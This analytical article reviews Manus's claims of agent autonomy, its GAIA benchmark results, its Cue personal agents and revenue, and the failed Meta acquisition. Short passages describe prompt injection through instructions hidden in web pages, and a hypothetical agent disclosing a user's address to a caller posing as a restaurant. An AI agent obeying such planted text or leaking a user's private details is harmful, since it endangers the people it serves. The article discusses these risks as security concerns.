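Li wanted people to stay involved in most serious work. When GeekPark asked whether users could already hand over a complex task and act as a "hands-off manager", he said no, though he thought it might be possible for general tasks by the end of 2025. For research reports, he advised asking for an outline, correcting it, and then adjusting each chapter as the AI wrote it. He also liked that OpenAI's Deep Research asked users a few questions before starting, since most people leave out something important in their first request.

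Li was willing to let agents handle small matters without their owners' approval. He imagined one person's agent inviting another person to dinner. The second person's agent would decide that the invitation was worth accepting and put it in the calendar, and its owner would find out that evening. The owner could cancel an unwanted dinner, so a mistake would do little harm. Letting an agent sign a lease without approval would be much riskier, and Li did expect agents to take over some of the work of people such as rental agents.

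He also wanted to limit what an agent could reach. He approved of Manus working in its own virtual machine, because an assistant should not have access to everything in its employer's life. But he thought a good agent would also need the photos and files that its user had agreed to share. The virtual machine protects the user's computer from mistakes, but it doesn't protect an email account or calendar that the user has connected.

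The livestream did not cover legal liability, such as who should pay if an agent bought the wrong ticket or sent a customer the wrong figures. Li came nearest to this when he explained why large companies were slow to release general agents. He said a start-up could launch a product that completed half of most people's tasks, but if Google, Microsoft or Huawei did so, everyone would criticise them. He was talking about their reputations, and did not say what a start-up would owe users whose tasks went wrong.

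## Have the founders' claims held up?

Manus's makers promised more than an agent that could complete half of most people's tasks. They said it could work without supervision. They had already staked the company on the idea that a shell, a product built on other companies' models, could be a lasting business, and they built a general agent when many investors preferred vertical ones. There is now more than a year and a half of evidence on these choices.

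### How autonomous was Manus?

Rai and colleagues reported that Ji called Manus "truly autonomous" when it launched, in contrast to agents that need supervision. By December 2025, Amazon, which supplies Manus with cloud computing, was advertising it as the "world's first fully autonomous AI agent" (Amazon, 2025).

The company's main evidence was its score on GAIA. According to BestHub's *First-Hand Look at Manus*, researchers at Meta and Hugging Face introduced this test in 2023 with 466 questions that require searching the web, using files and programming. Fortune (2025) described the questions as conceptually simple for people but hard for most digital agents. A question might ask which town on a band's 1998 tour had the smallest population. The agent would have to find the list of concerts, look up every town and return one name. People got about 90% of the questions right in 2023, while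 GPT-4 got about 15% even at the easiest level.

The scores below come from Manus's launch page, and the descriptions of the levels from Info-Tech Research Group's *Assessing Manus*.

| Level | What a question usually takes | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one tool and five steps | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | Five to ten steps with several tools | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
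| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% |

Each score counts only one attempt per question. The Manus team tested the agent with the same settings its customers had, and took OpenAI's figures from OpenAI's own announcement. The results support the claim that Manus was ahead of Deep Research on this test, though its lead varied by level. The one-point lead at Level 2 is at most four questions, even if all 466 questions had been at that level.

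Manus's GAIA scores are weaker support for calling it "truly autonomous". Manus got 42% of the hardest questions wrong, and a person who leaves an agent alone usually can't tell which answers are wrong. GAIA also grades only the final answer, so it doesn't test whether an agent would spend money sensibly or stop to ask before doing something it can't undo.

Early users had mixed experiences. Derya Unutmaz, who researches cancer immunotherapy at the Jackson Laboratory, praised the quality of the results but found Manus slower than Deep Research. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product" and thought the company had rushed to be first in order to attract investors. Rai and colleagues attributed the slowness and crashes to a probable shortage of computing power, which money can fix. The factual mistakes that users found are a more serious problem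 for an agent that is supposed to work alone.

Ji's phrase was accurate if he meant that Manus chose its own steps, but these reports don't support him if he meant that people could safely leave it to finish a job.

Manus did address the complaint about speed. In October 2025 it said the average task took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 in April. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that the same update raised task quality by 15% on Manus's internal measure. Despite these improvements, users still have to check the work.

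The leak of Manus's system files, which made ChinaTalk worry about security, was fairly harmless in itself. But an agent reads web pages and messages as well as its owner's requests, and if it can't reliably tell them apart, a stranger could hide an instruction in a page and have the agent carry it out. ChinaTalk did not show that anyone had attacked Manus this way, and its article dates from the product's first days. This possibility matters more now that Manus has given its agents access to money and telephones.

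### Agents with a phone and a wallet

On 28 September 2026 the company released Manus 2.0 and a separate app, Cue, for personal agents. According to *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026), each agent in Cue has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can send messages, answer and summarize the user's calls, and pay for things within a budget the user sets. At a restaurant, the user can scan a code and have the agent order or take a place in the queue. Several agents can share a group chat. In the company's example, one looks for venues for a launch event in New York, another draws up a shortlist and a third drafts the slides.

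Founder Park's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue* adds that in this example the user sets the direction and makes the final decision. Manus's new video editor similarly makes a first cut and leaves the user to finish it. This is a more modest idea of autonomy than the one Ji advertised in 2025, and probably a better one. Founder Park compiled the article from the company's own material, so it shows what Cue is meant to do but not how well it does it.

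The budget is a sensible protection, but it limits only financial losses. Suppose a user puts $60 in an agent's wallet and asks it to reserve a table, and a caller pretending to be the restaurant asks for a second deposit. The user can lose at most $60. But if the caller asks for the user's home address or when the family will be away, the budget doesn't stop the agent from answering.

Manus 2.0 has a related feature, Automations, which can start a task when an email or Slack message arrives. Previously, scheduled tasks started only at set times. If a user sets up an automation for incoming email, anyone who knows the address can start the agent. This is convenient when a customer writes in, but it makes the old security question more urgent.

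Xiao made a grander claim about Cue in a post on the Chinese social network Jike on 29 September. He wrote that something with its own phone number, email, payments, computer and enough intelligence could perhaps be called a "person", ifeng Tech reported. If so, he thought, the shell on top should change a great deal, and might become a group chat with many people and bots. He was now using "shell" for the part of his own product that he most wanted to develop. The comparison with a person leaves out responsibility, because the consequences of Cue's mistakes fall on its user, whereas a human assistant who gives away an address risks their own job and reputation.

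### Did the shell become a business?

Xiao had told investors that a perfected shell would be "a big deal", and customers did pay for Manus. According to TechNode (2025), Ji announced in Singapore on 20 August 2025 that revenue was running at $90 million a year. TechNode compared this with 2024 annual recurring revenue of $35 million for HeyGen, which makes AI videos, and $70 million for the products of the Chinese model company MiniMax. On 17 December, Manus said its annual recurring revenue (current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate) had passed $100 million eight months after launch. Including usage charges and other income, the rate was over $125 million.

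The growth may have been less steady than these milestones suggest. The December announcement also said the company had grown by more than 20% a month since it released Manus 1.5 in mid-October. If that refers to total revenue, two months of such growth would mean a rate of about $87 million in October, slightly below the August figure. Revenue would have been flat for two months until the new version came out. That would support the argument that product work matters, but weaken the idea that a shell keeps attracting customers by itself.

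Revenue is also a poor guide to profit when a company rents its models. Manus had processed more than 147 trillion tokens by December. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, that would have cost $147 million, more than the company could have earned since March. At 10 cents, it would have cost under $15 million. The real average depends on which models Manus used and how much of the text they were rereading, since model companies charge less for reread text.

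The team has been trying to reduce this bill. Manus 2.0 has a new harness, Cascade, which brings in specialised tools only when a project needs them. Constantin reports that in one test setup it used 23.2% fewer tokens than the old system, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run. Cost fell by more than token use, so something else must also have reduced it, perhaps cheaper models.

The other difficulty is that Manus competes with its supplier, Anthropic. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, argues that designing harnesses is the business of application companies, and gives Manus, Claude Code and Factory's Droids as examples of good ones. But Anthropic makes Claude Code, so the list also shows that a model company can make a good harness.

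### What the Meta deal does and doesn't test

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion, about twenty times its annual recurring revenue. Meta trains its own base models, so it was paying for things other than a model, such as Manus's harness, customers and team. The sale is quite strong evidence that a shell can be worth a lot, but not that it can last on its own, because the founders sold Manus less than ten months after launching it.

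The reversal had other causes. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025 and taken its team out of China. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Chinese state media later called this kind of move "bathing-style" expansion abroad, meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins to avoid regulation. The commerce ministry began looking into the deal in January. The authorities temporarily barred Xiao and Ji from leaving China. On 27 April 2026, the state planning agency's office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

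China Money Network dates Meta's break with Manus to June. The separation inconvenienced both shareholders and users. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that Manus would delete some users' data from after the purchase. Those users had to back up their files on 23 August and restore them on the 25th, with no access for about two days in between. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September with its founders in charge.

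A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Meta's purchase had already paid the original investors. After the order, the person said, Tencent, HongShan (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and others raised money to buy the shares back from Meta, then helped arrange a new round. Butterfly Effect announced that round, worth more than $500 million, on 8 October. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led it, and Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund took part, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao puts the company's value at $4 billion, twice Meta's price, though TechNode says the announcement gave no valuation.

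The April order shouldn't count against Xiao's argument about shells, because the regulators weren't judging whether Manus worked or made money. The October valuation is harder to interpret. Investors presumably cared about the company's growth, and OraCore's *Manus hits $450M run rate amid Meta deal fallout* cites an estimate by Sacra that revenue had reached an annual rate of $450 million by June 2026. But much of that growth would have come under Meta's ownership. According to Manus (2026), the product gained connections to Instagram and Meta's advertising manager in March. These may have brought in customers an independent shell would not have reached. Lianhe Zaobao also saw the funding as a sign of Chinese investors' enthusiasm for AI in general.

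The choice of model matters both commercially and politically. ChinaTalk wrote that running on Claude would make it illegal for Manus to operate in China, and TechNode reported that Manus served only overseas markets because it relied on American models. Manus is now recruiting in Beijing and preparing a Chinese version with domestic model makers. That version should be a better test of the shell than any valuation. If it works nearly as well on other models, much of the quality must come from the Manus team's own work, but if it is much worse, customers were mostly paying for Claude.

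Manus Flex, which the company introduced on 29 September, may provide another test. It lets customers use their own API key, the code that identifies them to a model company. Customers who already pay for the model directly can more easily judge what the shell is worth.

### General or vertical agents?

The investors Zhang Peng questioned at AGI Playground in June 2025 had reasons to favour narrow products. Jiang Shanshan, speaking for herself and not for Alibaba, distinguished a tool that makes people more efficient from an agent that can deliver the finished result in a particular field. She thought good products would collect high-quality data from their trade and use it to improve. Santi Subotovsky was looking for applications built for one industry, job or use. He expected large platforms to cover many kinds of work eventually, but thought companies needed to start small.

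Founder Park put bolder takeaways above the talk. According to one in NetEase's copy, general agents are a "hero narrative" in which only a few have a chance, while vertical agents offer ordinary founders plenty of openings. According to another, the label hardly matters, because a vertical agent that solves more and more problems may become a general one. Founder Park doesn't say which investor made either point.

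Xiao still favors general agents. In his September 2026 post he compared Manus to a business that sells computers. People may buy a computer mainly for work, he wrote, but one that couldn't play videos or games would be "a bit boring". The comparison explains why a general agent appeals to users, who don't have to know in advance what they will need it for. But people who buy a computer to do their accounts usually also buy accounting software made by specialists.

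Tencent ran into this problem with WorkBuddy, its general agent for office work. 数智前线's *从办公Agent到开放平台，WorkBuddy在赌什么？* (2026) describes an article that caused a stir inside Tencent in June. Its writer had used WorkBuddy for three months and found that it could answer many questions about a company's management software but couldn't get far into the actual business. Yu Hongxiao, who runs WorkBuddy's open platform, gave the example of closing the month-end accounts. The bank statements are at the bank, the invoices in the tax system and the vouchers in the company's own software, so the agent often can't reach them. If it does reach them and finds $300 less in the bank than in the books, somebody may have missed a payment or entered a receipt twice, or the money may still be on its way. An experienced bookkeeper can often tell which is likely from knowledge of the company that the model lacks.

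A speaker from Tencent similarly said on the Sinica Podcast that as models get better at turning complicated inputs into outputs, a company's advantage depends more on giving them the right context. This favours vertical agents, whose makers can spend years collecting the records and learning the habits of one trade.

The best argument for general agents is that much of this can be added later. Manus has connectors for Slack, Notion, Google Drive and Shopify, and since January 2026 it has supported Agent Skills, written instructions for particular kinds of work. If the bookkeeper writes down how to trace a missing $300, a general agent can read it. The vertical company keeps its advantage where the data is private, the knowledge is hard to write down, or customers want a supplier who understands the trade well enough to answer for mistakes. Tencent seems to accept part of this argument. Its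 head of partnerships, Lin Zuolu, said it opened WorkBuddy to outside software companies on 2 September because it couldn't do everything alone.

Manus 2.0 has moved in the same direction, with specialist environments for editing video and making games. GeekPark (极客公园), in *Manus 正式发布 2.0* (2026), described it as an attempt to bundle all the most popular uses of AI. So neither general nor specialised agents have clearly won the market, and some of the largest general products are becoming collections of specialised ones.

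By then China's biggest technology companies were also competing to make general office agents. Zhang Peng discussed this with Wang Hua, a managing partner of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, and Tan Shaoqing, whose start-up Floatboat.ai makes a work agent, in a conversation that GeekPark published on 4 September 2026. ByteDance had launched Doubao Work and moved several product teams into its Doubao division. WorkBuddy had passed ten million monthly users, and Alibaba was combining its agents with its workplace app, DingTalk. Wang thought the big companies were acting out of fear. If competing turned out to be a mistake, he said, they would waste a few billion, but staying out might be fatal.

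Wang still considered the large companies' arrival good for start-ups, because they were teaching millions of people what an agent could do and, since computing is expensive, had to charge for agents. He said Chinese users had once refused to pay more than about 10 yuan a month for software, but programmers and other experts would now accept 68 or 98. He also argued that the giants' only real advantage was money, since their old data and users wouldn't automatically help them in a new market. But he had said earlier that a product for ordinary consumers probably needed a large company's traffic and resources. Overall, his remarks are more encouraging for a vertical start-up than for an independent general agent like Manus. Wang invests in start-ups and Tan runs one, so both had reasons to be optimistic, though Tan said his company's payment and retention rates had clearly risen since the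 large companies arrived.

Tan was less hopeful about the form these products take. He expected that as agents became able to take the initiative, people would stop managing them through a workbench, where they choose a project folder and type instructions. "The smarter the model," he said, the less it needs a middle layer such as WorkBuddy. This would hurt any shell whose main attraction is its interface, including a vertical one.

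But he didn't think the whole shell would disappear. He said the harness becomes more important as tasks get longer. His team ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap Chinese model, on five well-known benchmarks and got higher scores with Floatboat's harness than with the official one. Wang put more weight on the model. He thought WorkBuddy had succeeded partly because Tencent let it use models from other companies, while ByteDance's own model had weaknesses that showed in long office tasks. If he is right, a good harness can't make up for a weak model, and being able to change suppliers is one of an application company's main advantages over companies that train their own models.
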